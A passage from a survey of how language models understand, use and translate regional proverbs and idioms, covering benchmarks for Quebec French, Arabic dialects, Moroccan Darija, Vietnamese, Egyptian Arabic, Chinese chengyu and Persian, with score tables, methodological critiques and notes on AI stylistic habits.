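|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B (base version) | 85% | 57% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 82% | 54% |
| Chocolatine 2 14B | 72% | 11% |

GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models, was only about eight points less accurate on Quebec expressions than on metropolitan ones, but its error rate was nearly six times as high (9.9% compared with 1.7%). A newer model doesn't necessarily close the gap. Gemini 3 Pro had the best metropolitan score, 99.1%, but its Quebec score of 81% was ten points below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

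The models had nearly as much trouble with single words as with whole expressions. A third set contained 171 Quebec words, such as "tiguidou", which people say when something has gone very well. A model's score on these words typically differed by only 5.5 points from its score on the expressions. Beauchemin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the difficulty lies in regional vocabulary and culture and has little to do with grammar.

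Chocolatine's scores look like the clearest evidence that more training in French is not enough for a model to understand Quebec expressions. Its developer adapted it to French using English texts machine-translated into standard French, and it did no better than guessing on them. The weakest results need more caution. Gemma 2 9B scored 2% on the Quebec expressions and 0.4% on the metropolitan ones, although random guessing should score about 10%. Scores that low suggest that the model often didn't reply with an option number, which the instructions required. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest instead that training on metropolitan French led the below-chance models to wrong answers, but this can't explain why Gemma did even worse on metropolitan French.

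The two collections may also differ in difficulty. The main source for metropolitan French is a book of the French public's 1,001 favourite expressions, whereas most of the Quebec expressions come from general dictionaries, which tend to include sayings that few people use any more. Part of the gap could therefore reflect rarer expressions in the Quebec collection, but nobody has yet checked this by giving both tests to speakers of the two dialects.

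### Standard Arabic and the dialects

In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries. Each conversation has the same content in Modern Standard Arabic and in the country's dialect. The model picks the culturally appropriate reply from three options.

The ArabCulture-Dialogue dataset tests knowledge of customs, not figures of speech. *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the researchers work, describes one conversation from the dataset. A man carries an incense burner among the guests at an Emirati wedding, and a visitor asks what he was doing. The correct reply is that he was perfuming the guests to honour them. The wrong replies are that he was disinfecting the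 hall or staging a folk performance.

The last two columns of the table divide the standard Arabic conversations into those about customs that several countries share and those about customs specific to one country.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect | Shared customs | One country's customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| SILMA-9B | 78% | 72% | 83% | 72% |
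| Hala-9B | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 61% | 71% | 62% |

Putting the conversation into dialect lowered the smaller models' scores by about five to seven points. GPT-5 did very slightly better in dialect on this task, although MBZUAI's article reports that every model did worse. Local customs were a larger obstacle than dialect for every model in the table. However, the comparison between shared and local customs is less strict than the dialect comparison, because it uses different questions for each.

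The test may understate how hard dialect is for models. The dialect versions are translations, and Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that some still follow the phrasing of the standard Arabic. People writing to a friend or a chatbot aren't translating from a standard text, so their phrasing may differ more from standard Arabic.

Understanding a dialect is also easier than writing in it. When GPT-5 had to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, another run of GPT-5 rated its replies 0.96 out of 1, but an automatic language identifier matched only 45% of them to the right country, compared with 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored zero for the United Arab Emirates, Libya, Sudan and Yemen. These zeros may reflect the identifier as much as the model, since a single short reply may contain nothing that distinguishes one Gulf country from another.

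North Africa was the hardest region in ArabCulture-Dialogue, as it was among the Arabic varieties in WISDOM. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* looks at one North African dialect. The researchers asked 19 models for English translations that conveyed the meaning of 423 Moroccan idioms, metaphors and proverbs on their own, and of 1,801 sentences containing such expressions. A Gemini model rated how well each translation preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5.

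| Model | Expression alone | In a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.13 | 3.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.96 | 3.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.67 | 3.18 |
| Atlas-Chat 27B | 2.37 | 2.87 |
| ALLaM 7B | 1.85 | 2.55 |
| Jais 6.7B | 1.84 | 2.16 |

Six worked examples raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on expressions alone to 3.84 and GPT-4.1's to 3.75. Three Moroccan raters scored 20 translations from each model, and their averages for the leading systems were closer together: 3.55 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.52 for GPT-4.1, and 3.32 for Atlas-Chat 27B, a model trained specifically on Moroccan Arabic.

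The test may slightly overstate the large models' ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated many of the expressions, which native speakers then corrected or rejected. Sayings that neither model could generate had to come from the annotators' memory or existing collections.

In a second task, the models chose between a literal and a figurative translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the figurative one for only 39% of the expressions, below the 50% expected from guessing, but for 97% after seeing six examples. GPT-4.1 went from 61% to 96%. Six examples can't have taught either model several hundred Moroccan sayings, so they must mainly have shown which kind of translation the researchers wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 50% on the expressions even with the examples, although its own translations were among the best.

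### How explanations go wrong

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to explain 1,636 Vietnamese idioms and proverbs in Vietnamese. Their paper, *VIVID*, describes four kinds of mistake, which scores alone don't show.

1. **Finding a figure where there is none.** *Da đồng lông móc* describes the hide and hair of a buffalo and is practical advice for choosing one. Models often took it as a metaphor for somebody's personality. Do and colleagues call this "literal over-interpretation", a confusing name for reading too much into a literal saying.
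2. **Misreading old or rare words.** Another saying recommends selling a buffalo with a patch of colour on its tail and ploughing with one that has a patch on its forehead. The word for such a patch, *lang*, can also mean a sweet potato. GPT-4o understood the saying when it had no examples, but after seeing three worked examples it chose the potato.
3. **Losing the folk knowledge behind a saying.** The researchers give *Cấy tháng Chạp đạp không đổ*, which says that rice planted in the last month of the lunar year will stand even if somebody kicks it, as a saying of the kind that causes this trouble. A reader who knows nothing about rice planting can easily mistake a farmer's experience for a lesson about perseverance.
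4. **Flattening the tone.** *Tốt mẽ khoe màu* mocks people who show off a fine appearance. Models often read it as a recommendation of humility. The two readings approve of much the same behaviour, but someone who quotes the saying is sneering at a person, and an agent that hears only the moral misses the insult.

GPT-4.1 rated the explanations from 0 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 2.46, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.29 and Qwen3 14B 1.09. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest on purely literal sayings (1.70) and highest on sayings with literary words of Chinese origin (3.04). Its low score on literal sayings fits the strong preference for figurative readings that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed on MIDI. Asking what a proverb means probably encourages that preference, because people rarely ask about sayings meant literally.

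Examples can make a model's explanations worse. GPT-4o correctly explained *chưa lại người* as not having recovered from an illness, but after being given the three examples, it explained the phrase as a metaphor for immaturity. Do and colleagues think the model was copying the examples' moralising tone. GPT-4o's average score fell to 2.04, while Gemini's rose to 2.60.

The absolute scores are doubtful. To check the automatic judge, the researchers had GPT-4o explain 200 randomly chosen sayings without examples, and both the judge and human raters scored its explanations at about 3.5. In the main test, GPT-4o, again without examples, scored a full point lower. Sampling alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large, and it needs to be explained before the claim that even the best models are less than half right can be accepted. The comparisons between kinds of saying are probably more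 reliable, because they come from a single run.

In Moroccan Arabic, the common mistake was instead to translate too literally. Annotators examined 100 translations by GPT-4.1 and found 57 correct and 43 too literal, with a change of meaning in seven cases. Atlas-Chat 9B had 34 correct translations and 41 literal ones. It translated a proverb meaning roughly "like mother, like son" as a statement about a child who wears a bib to look like a baby. The smallest Jais model got three right and mostly invented content.

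Some of these literal translations obscure the meaning less than others. GPT-4.1 rendered one saying as "He couldn't handle one elephant, and they gave him more elephants", and most English readers would gather that somebody already overburdened had been given even more to do. But they would not guess that "There is dough in his belly" describes a man who is hiding something.

### Text, spelling, history and size

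Researchers' main explanations for the uneven results are that some varieties have less text, dialects lack a fixed spelling, sayings rely on local history, and some of the models are small.

The most obvious explanation for these differences is the amount of training text. It fits the high scores for Italian and Mandarin and the low ones for Mauritanian Arabic. It might also explain why the literary Vietnamese words were easier than the other rare ones, since literary words tend to appear in writing. But none of these studies tested this directly by counting how often an expression appears in a model's training data. Beauchemin and colleagues suspect that the proprietary models did well on Quebec French because they were trained on more of it, possibly including the web pages used to create the test, but point out that outsiders can't check.

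The varieties in WISDOM differ in the amount of text and in almost everything else, including the kinds of sources their proverbs come from. The Syrian proverbs are from a book about a single region, Suwayda, and the Mandarin ones concentrate on social, military and political themes. A low score may therefore reflect a thorough collector who included sayings that few people know.

The effect of spelling is easier to isolate. Most Arabic dialects have no official spelling, and the dialect half of ArabCulture-Dialogue contains 40% more distinct words than the standard half, although it is slightly shorter overall. Al Kautsar and colleagues think the lack of a standard spelling may be the reason. This would make learning harder, because a word spelled three ways appears less often in each form. Since each dialogue exists in both versions, the five to seven points that the smaller models lost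 are a fair estimate of dialect's total effect on their scores, including spelling, vocabulary and grammar. GPT-5 lost nothing, so spelling is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the strongest models when they read. Quebec French supports the same conclusion, because most models did worse on it even though its spelling is largely that of France.

There is indirect evidence that local knowledge affects performance. Customs specific to one country were harder for models than shared ones, even in standard Arabic, where dialect played no part. Naming the country and region raised Hala-9B's score in standard Arabic from 78% to 82%, and that of Fanar, another Arabic model, from 39% to 62%. The names add no facts about weddings, so these models must have already learned some of the customs but not applied them to the conversation. The effects of local history and the amount of available text are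 still hard to separate, because fewer people write about a custom that only one country follows.

Comparing a large model from one company with a small model from another can't isolate the effect of size, because they were also trained on different text. Chafik and colleagues warn that the gap between the proprietary and open models in WISDOM largely reflects size, since the open models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Comparisons within one model family are more useful. Attia and colleagues had models from several families explain Arabic proverbs and Egyptian idioms, and used another model to rate the explanations.

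| Family | Smaller and larger model | Proverbs | Egyptian idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 70B | 2.11 → 3.19 | 1.53 → 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B and 32B | 2.53 → 3.20 | 2.06 → 2.21 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B and 32B | 2.93 → 3.46 | 2.18 → 2.41 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B and 27B | 2.93 → 3.05 | 2.09 → 2.19 |

The larger model did better in every family, but it gained much less on the Egyptian idioms than on the proverbs, except in Gemma 2, where both gains were small. Size did not explain all the differences between models. Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers designed for multilingual use, beat a Llama model more than twice its size. In the Moroccan study, Atlas-Chat scored 1.67 with 2 billion parameters, 2.25 with 9 billion and 2.37 with 27 billion, whereas AceGPT scored the same with 7 billion as with 13 billion. On Quebec French, the scores of seven models with 32 billion parameters ranged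 from 4% to 54%.

Comparing specialised models with general ones of similar size helps show what kind of training text matters. On Moroccan expressions, Atlas-Chat 9B beat ALLaM 7B and Jais 6.7B, two models built for Arabic more generally. But on VIVID, the Vietnamese model GreenMind 14B only tied with the multilingual Qwen3 14B, with both scoring 1.09, and none of the French-specialised models reached the top group on Quebec expressions. Training text in the right language seems to help most when it comes from the community that uses the sayings, although the models also differ in other ways.

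Models can do well even in a language with relatively little text. In *MasalBench* (2026), multilingual models did well on Persian proverbs that appeared in context, and model size and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) contributed most. On Quebec French, instruction tuning added only about two points on average. The difference may be due to context, which the Quebec test didn't provide.

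## Using proverbs and idioms in a reply

An agent that understands a proverb may still quote it at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. Language learners make the same mistakes, and Chinese exams include questions on misused idioms. *Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on such questions to test language models on chengyu, four-character idioms that mostly come from classical literature and old stories. Its examples show that a speaker has to know much more than an idiom's meaning to use it correctly.

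### What makes an expression fit

Some expressions apply only to certain things. By the standard of the exams, "as vast as a sea of smoke" can describe a huge number of books but not the goods at a trade fair. A washing machine can't "volunteer itself", because that idiom is about people. The strength of the expression must also suit the occasion. "Earth-shaking" is too strong for buying a coffee, unless the speaker is joking.

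The speaker also has to choose an idiom whose connotations fit the situation. The chengyu for "itching to make a move" sounds like plain eagerness but implies bad intentions, so it is odd to use it for students who want to study journalism. Wishing "smooth sailing" to a man who has just lost his family in an accident is kindly meant but far too cheerful.

Register, the level of formality, matters too. A literary idiom that suits an essay can sound pompous in a text message.

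Whether a figurative expression is acceptable also depends on who is listening and their relationship to the speaker. An agent is neither the trainee's friend nor the owner of the bakery, so the water-sellers proverb may be less acceptable coming from it. If a user calls himself a stubborn old goat, he is joking about himself, and it would be rude for an agent to agree in the same words.

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can match an expression to a situation and recognise the attitude it conveys. They have studied register much less, and the main tests never vary who is speaking to whom.

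### From understanding to use in Egyptian Arabic

Attia and colleagues made the most direct comparison between understanding an idiom and using it. They tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 open models. Newer versions have since replaced all of them. The researchers created Kinayat, a set of 325 colloquial Egyptian idioms from a 1949 book. In one idiom, a bean doesn't get wet in somebody's mouth, which means the person can't keep a secret because the words come out before a bean would have had time to get wet. Another, "walking on eggshells", looks familiar to an English speaker but describes a person who walks slowly and cautiously.

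In the understanding task, a model chose between two explanations of an expression, so guessing would score 50%. For the Arabic expressions, GPT-4.1 was given only the correct explanation and wrote a plausible but false one as the other option.

| Expressions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English proverbs, in a conversation | 394 | 95.7% |
| English proverbs, alone | 394 | 90.9% |
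| Arabic proverbs from 20 varieties | 198 | 86.6% |
| Egyptian idioms | 325 | 76.3% |

The hierarchy that Attia and colleagues describe as consistent holds for the average but not for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 93% on the English proverbs without context, 98% on the Arabic ones and 97% on the Egyptian idioms. Five of the six proprietary models did better on Arabic proverbs than on English ones without context. Most of the decline came from the weaker open models. Mistral 7B scored 86% on the English proverbs and 52% on the Egyptian idioms, which is little better than guessing.

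The models could supply the last word of 75% of the English proverbs but only 11% of the Arabic ones. They often recognised the meaning of a proverb they couldn't complete, as GPT-4o did with Korean idioms.

The researchers built the use task from 150 of the more familiar idioms.

1. GPT-4.1 wrote an Egyptian Arabic sentence containing each idiom. A native speaker checked all the sentences and changed or replaced 77 of them.
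2. The native speaker chose another idiom from Kinayat as a plausible wrong answer.
3. The model saw the sentence with a blank where the idiom had been, and chose which of the two idioms belonged there.

The models also did the understanding task on the same 150 idioms, once with each idiom alone and once with its complete sentence as context.

| Model | Use | Understanding, idiom alone | Understanding, with sentence |
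|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.0% | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 75.3% | 84.7% | 94.0% |
| ALLaM 7B | 68.7% | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.0% | 48.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of all 22 | 64.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% |

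Every model did worse at using the idioms than at understanding them, by 14.1 percentage points on average. Adding the sentence to the understanding task raised the average score by 10.7 points.

With only two options, lucky guesses hide part of the gap. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

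By this calculation, the average model knew the answer to 57% of the understanding questions but only 29% of the use questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 91% and 71%.

When the sentences included the idiom, the models usually picked the right explanation, so the sentences must have contained good clues to what the speaker meant. The models had more trouble getting from that meaning to the right idiom. In the understanding task, the options are plain explanations in standard Arabic, and a model with a vague idea of the idiom can often rule one out. In the use task, both options are idioms, so a model that knows neither of them well has no plain explanation to compare them with.

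This means some of the gap may come from shallow understanding rather than a separate weakness in use. An automatic judge gave the models' own explanations of the Egyptian idioms an average of 2.19 out of 5, where 2 means a significant misunderstanding. People who rated a sample of 220 explanations scored them slightly lower. The models also did worse when they had to pick out the wrong explanation instead of the right one. Their score of 78.5% on a two-option understanding test therefore overstates their understanding.

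The wrong answers may also have been harder in the use task, since a person chose them, while a model wrote those in the other task. For example, 15 of the 22 models rejected the correct idiom, *ibn haram*, although none had misunderstood it. Guessing would have produced about 11 errors. A result worse than guessing may mean that the other idiom fits the sentence just as well. Here, the models may also have been avoiding an insult, because *ibn haram* literally calls somebody illegitimate. Scores from native speakers on the same questions would help to separate these explanations.

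Among open models with up to 32 billion parameters, size explained 60% of the variation in use scores but only 27% of the variation in understanding. Training on Arabic helped some models, such as ALLaM 7B, which scored higher on use than GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. But in Attia and colleagues' results, the Arabic models averaged 57.8% and the multilingual open models 60.8%, although they write that Arabic models had the advantage in this task.

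The sentences cover a narrow range of social situations. The word for "work" appears 29 times in the 150 sentences, and none of the sentences that the native speaker left unchanged addresses or describes a woman. The task can show whether a model picks a suitable idiom for a lazy colleague, but not whether it would avoid that idiom when speaking to the colleague's mother.

### Recognising the attitude

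To test connotation, Attia and colleagues had three native speakers of Egyptian Arabic label expressions as positive, negative or neutral. All three agreed on 104 of the 150 idioms but only 105 of the 198 proverbs. The researchers then tested 20 models on these agreed expressions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the human label for 85.6% of the idioms and 74.0% of the proverbs.

Replacing the expression with a plain explanation raised the best scores to about 90% for idioms and 87% for proverbs. So limited knowledge of the expressions caused some of the models' mistakes, but the models still made others when given the meaning.

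The models identified the connotation correctly only about 50% of the time on average, but this figure is misleading because some of them probably gave nearly every idiom the same label. ALLaM 7B interpreted 85% of the idioms correctly but got the connotation of only 19% right, and it did no better with the explanations. Jais 13B scored 9% with or without them. Both models scored well below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three labels.

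Testing only expressions that everyone agreed on is fairer, but it removes the cases that need the most judgement. Three people from one country disagreed about nearly half of the proverbs. The attitude a proverb expresses often depends on what the speaker applies it to, so a model that has learned a fixed label for it would sometimes be wrong.

Models did much better on Chinese idioms. Fu and colleagues had eight models classify 540 chengyu as positive or negative, and all scored between 95% and 98%. Some of these idioms are misleading if read literally, such as "brushing off hats and celebrating together," which sounds cheerful but describes people who expect to profit from a friend's corrupt influence. But the test is easier than the Egyptian one because it has no neutral label and the researchers removed ambiguous idioms. Chengyu are also far better documented than colloquial Egyptian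 phrases.

### Completing a dialogue

A multiple-choice test in English, Korean and Chinese comes closer to conversation. The model being tested fills a blank in a dialogue by choosing from four options. The test has 800 dialogues in each language, divided equally among similes, metaphors, idioms and sarcastic remarks. GPT-4o adapted figurative sentences from an English collection, replacing idioms with Korean or Chinese equivalents, and wrote a dialogue of three or four turns around each sentence. Native speakers corrected the results.

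For comparison, the test's designers also had the models label single sentences as figurative or literal. They report that every model scored much lower on the dialogues than on this recognition task. The table gives F1 scores for five of the nine models, with recognition before the arrow and dialogue after it. F1 accounts for both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | English | Korean | Chinese |
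|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.85 → 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.79 |
| Yiyan (from Baidu) | 0.82 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.77 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 0.76 → 0.59 | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.74 → 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.72 → 0.20 |

The claim is wrong for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did slightly better on the dialogues in Korean and clearly better in Chinese. For the other models, most of the scores did fall, but the two tasks are not equally hard to guess. A model that guessed would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. A common correction is

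adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

This adjusted score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adjusted scores are 0.68 for recognition and 0.63 for dialogue in English, 0.58 and 0.60 in Korean, and 0.70 and 0.67 in Chinese. Gemini's adjusted score is higher for dialogue in all three languages. Across the nine models and three languages, the dialogue score is higher in 14 of the 27 comparisons. The correction is only approximate for F1 scores, but it removes most of the evidence for a general drop. Several small models still fail in Chinese, where Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing.

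The results also differ greatly by type of figurative speech. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 on idioms in each of the three languages, and Gemini scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Neither model scored above 0.50 on sarcasm. Sarcasm makes up a quarter of the test, so it lowers the overall scores considerably, although it has little to do with choosing a proverb or an idiom.

Some of the questions also require some vocabulary but very little social judgement. In one English example, somebody describes a car running over a toy, and the options for what the car did to it are "caressed", "hummed", "patted" and "pummeled". The Egyptian study has the same number of options in both tasks, so it is much better evidence of a gap between understanding and use.

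### Detecting misuse and filling a blank

Besides connotation, Fu and colleagues tested two skills that a writer needs. In the misuse task, a model reads 572 sentences, each with a marked chengyu, and decides whether the idiom is used correctly. In the open task, the model reads 1,825 longer passages, each with an idiom missing. For each passage it suggests five chengyu, starting with the best, without being given options.

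| Model | Misuse task | Missing idiom, first suggestion | Missing idiom, any of five | Suggestions found in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 40% | 61% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 34% | 49% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 27% | 42% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 25% | 37% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% | 24% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 24% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 18% | 32% | 70% |
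| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 15% | 31% | 87% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B could hardly tell correct uses of idioms from incorrect ones, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing on the misuse task, although both correctly identified the attitude of more than 95% of the idioms. A model can evidently recognise that an idiom is negative without being able to tell whether it is used correctly.

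In most of the example mistakes, DeepSeek-R1 was too strict. It treated an idiom about sending out an army without a just cause as purely military, and rejected a sentence that applied it to bureaucracy. It also rejected "numerous and varied" as a description of characters in a book, because people more often use the phrase for things. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify R1's errors, and it attributed 57% of them to misunderstanding the idiom's meaning. But misunderstanding an idiom is not clearly distinct from interpreting it too narrowly.

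The answer key has a weakness too. Most of the correct sentences come from ordinary text online, while the incorrect ones come from exams and teaching websites, which often apply a stricter standard than people follow in everyday writing. Fu and colleagues say that such misuse is very common among human writers, so a model that learned from their text would accept some of it. An agent that uses an idiom as most people do might therefore fail the test even if nobody would mind its usage in conversation.

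The scores for the missing idiom probably understate how often the suggestions fit, because only the author's original idiom counts as correct. One passage, for example, describes research in which a single misstep means starting again, and several chengyu about caution would suit it. Allowing five suggestions reduces this problem but can't remove it, since all five may fit without including the original.

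Even so, models have far more trouble producing an idiom than choosing one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% on ChID, an older test in which models choose from a list of candidates, compared with 40% for its first suggestion in the open task, though the two tests use different passages. A dialogue agent writing a reply has no list to choose from, as in the open task.

Between 13% and 33% of the suggestions were not in the study's dictionary of 31,648 idioms. Some of these may be ordinary four-character phrases that people do use, so the figures don't directly measure how often models invented idioms. Sticking to real idioms is also not enough, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest share of suggestions in the dictionary but the lowest score for choosing the right one.

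### Inventing a Persian proverb

Speakers of a language can judge whether an expression exists more reliably than a dictionary can. Hosseini and colleagues, who had found that some models readily accept fake Persian sayings, also had the models produce sayings. They gave each model the meanings of 200 real Persian idioms and proverbs, one at a time, and asked for an expression that matched. Two native speakers sorted the replies, and a third settled their disagreements.

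| Model | Real and correct | Real but wrong | Invented or literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 24.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0% | 23.5% | 69.5% |

The last column includes plain phrases that aren't idioms as well as made-up sayings. Rewording the meanings with GPT-4o made little difference for most of the models.

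These errors would affect a conversation in different ways. Persian speakers call a person who feels superior to others "a special thread spun separately". A model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which isn't a real saying. A Persian speaker would be puzzled and might ask what it meant. The expected idiom for regretting a mistake and resolving never to repeat it was "to burn the back of one's hand". A model answered with "to break a vow", a real expression that implies repeating the mistake. If an agent said this to a user who had just promised to give up gambling, it would sound like an accusation.

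For a learner of Persian, the invented saying may be worse, because the learner can't tell that it is new and may repeat it. Making up a good image is useful as long as the agent doesn't present it as something Persian speakers say.

The agent could check its own suggestion before using it, and the results suggest this might help. Qwen3 produced an invented or literal phrase for about 70% of the meanings, but it accepted only 21% of the researchers' fakes. If it simply tended to reject phrases, however, its check would also discard good proverbs.

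A second model can't reliably check the replies either. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the replies into the same three groups, using web search. GPT-4.1's labels matched the native speakers' for 62% to 72% of replies, depending on which model wrote them, and Gemini's matched for 65% to 76%. GPT-4.1 often misclassified nonexistent expressions as real ones with the wrong meaning.

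### Figures of speech that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the model has to supply or judge an expression. There is little evidence on how often agents use proverbs and idioms unprompted. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that idioms are less common in AI text than in human writing, but it bases this on a single 2023 study of models that are long out of date.

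The evidence on stock phrases and imagery is better. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents large collections of AI-written English and Czech that match existing collections of human text. The phrase "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in the English collection. It comes mainly from instruction-tuned models and is rare or absent in the output of models without that tuning. One plausible explanation is that developers pass such phrases on by training new models on text from older ones.

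Recent models also seem to make frequent use of metaphors that pair a lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things. Clark, Martin and Mahowald collected chat, coding sessions and essays from 14 models for *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026). The nine larger models, which included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, all did this more often than human writers. For example, one chat reply included the clause "the whole conversation is eating its own tail". Readers can interpret such sentences, but earlier research on reading suggests that the mismatch takes extra effort.

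Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards brevity, which would favor phrases like "this asymmetry bites" over longer literal explanations. The chat comparison is imperfect because the human text came from film and television subtitles and the AI conversations involved a simulated user. The habit can change, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read.

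In the clearest case from real conversations, ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, though these figures don't show what share of replies contained either word.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a more playful style. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other replies. During training, the reward meant to encourage the personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to replies without the personality, probably in part because developers trained the model on its own answers.

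OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. The episode shows that an agent's figurative style can come from a small training incentive and have nothing to do with the user's culture.

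OpenAI's account also provides some of the limited evidence on how users react. OpenAI began to look into verbal habits after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and it describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. Repetition seems to have been the main irritation. However, complaints come from people annoyed enough to write in, and these complaints don't show how users would react to a proverb from their own community.

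Repetition is also a problem when a user asks for imagery from a particular culture. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete English sentences such as "Death is like ..." without clichés. They collected 20 metaphors for each combination of concept (time, death, success, family or freedom) and culture (the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or none stated).

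Of the model's 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot shattering and the air inside it rejoining the sky, an image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of its metaphors for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Its metaphors for success in India were more varied and included stepwells, hand-woven cloth and musical training.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the metaphors with no stated culture were closest to the American ones. These metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones than to another country's in 6 of 20 comparisons, and significantly closer to the other country's in 2. The other 12 showed no significant difference. The researchers describe the default as frequently Western, but these results show a leaning only on some subjects, chiefly death and time. Replies in Hindi or Portuguese might show a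 different pattern.

The clay pot is a genuine Indian image, and a single user who asked for an Indian image would have little reason to object to it. But India has many religions and ways of speaking about death. The agent would probably also offer the clay pot to a Muslim or Christian family in Kerala that wanted help with a eulogy, unless they told it more about themselves.

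## Finding an equivalent expression in another language

A dialogue agent translating a proverb can translate it word for word, state its meaning, substitute an equivalent expression from the target language, or keep the image and explain it. Each option loses something, and how much that matters depends on who will read the translation.

### One proverb, four translations

Suppose an Indonesian user wants to tease an English-speaking colleague whose son is just like him. The user types *Rebung tidak jauh dari rumpunnya*, a proverb about bamboo that Liu and colleagues pair with the English "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree."

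1. Translating the words gives "Bamboo shoots are not far from the clump". The colleague can probably work this out if the son has just come up. But it no longer sounds like something everybody says, and without the context it could be a remark about gardening.
2. Stating the meaning gives "Children take after their parents". Nobody will misunderstand this, but the image has gone, and most of the teasing with it.
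3. Substituting a local equivalent gives "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree". It reads naturally, and the colleague recognises it at once as a proverb. He also hears whatever attitude English speakers attach to the apple, which may differ from what the user meant.
4. Keeping the image and explaining it gives "We say a bamboo shoot is never far from its clump, meaning he's just like you". This preserves the most, but it is long, and a tease that comes with an explanation is a weaker tease.

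The Chinese counterpart loses more in translation. In it, dragons beget dragons, phoenixes beget phoenixes, and a rat's son knows how to dig holes. Dragons and phoenixes have a symbolic importance in China that an English reader may miss, especially one who knows dragons mainly as monsters. Both the English proverb about the apple and a plain statement of the meaning omit the contrast between grand families and humble ones.

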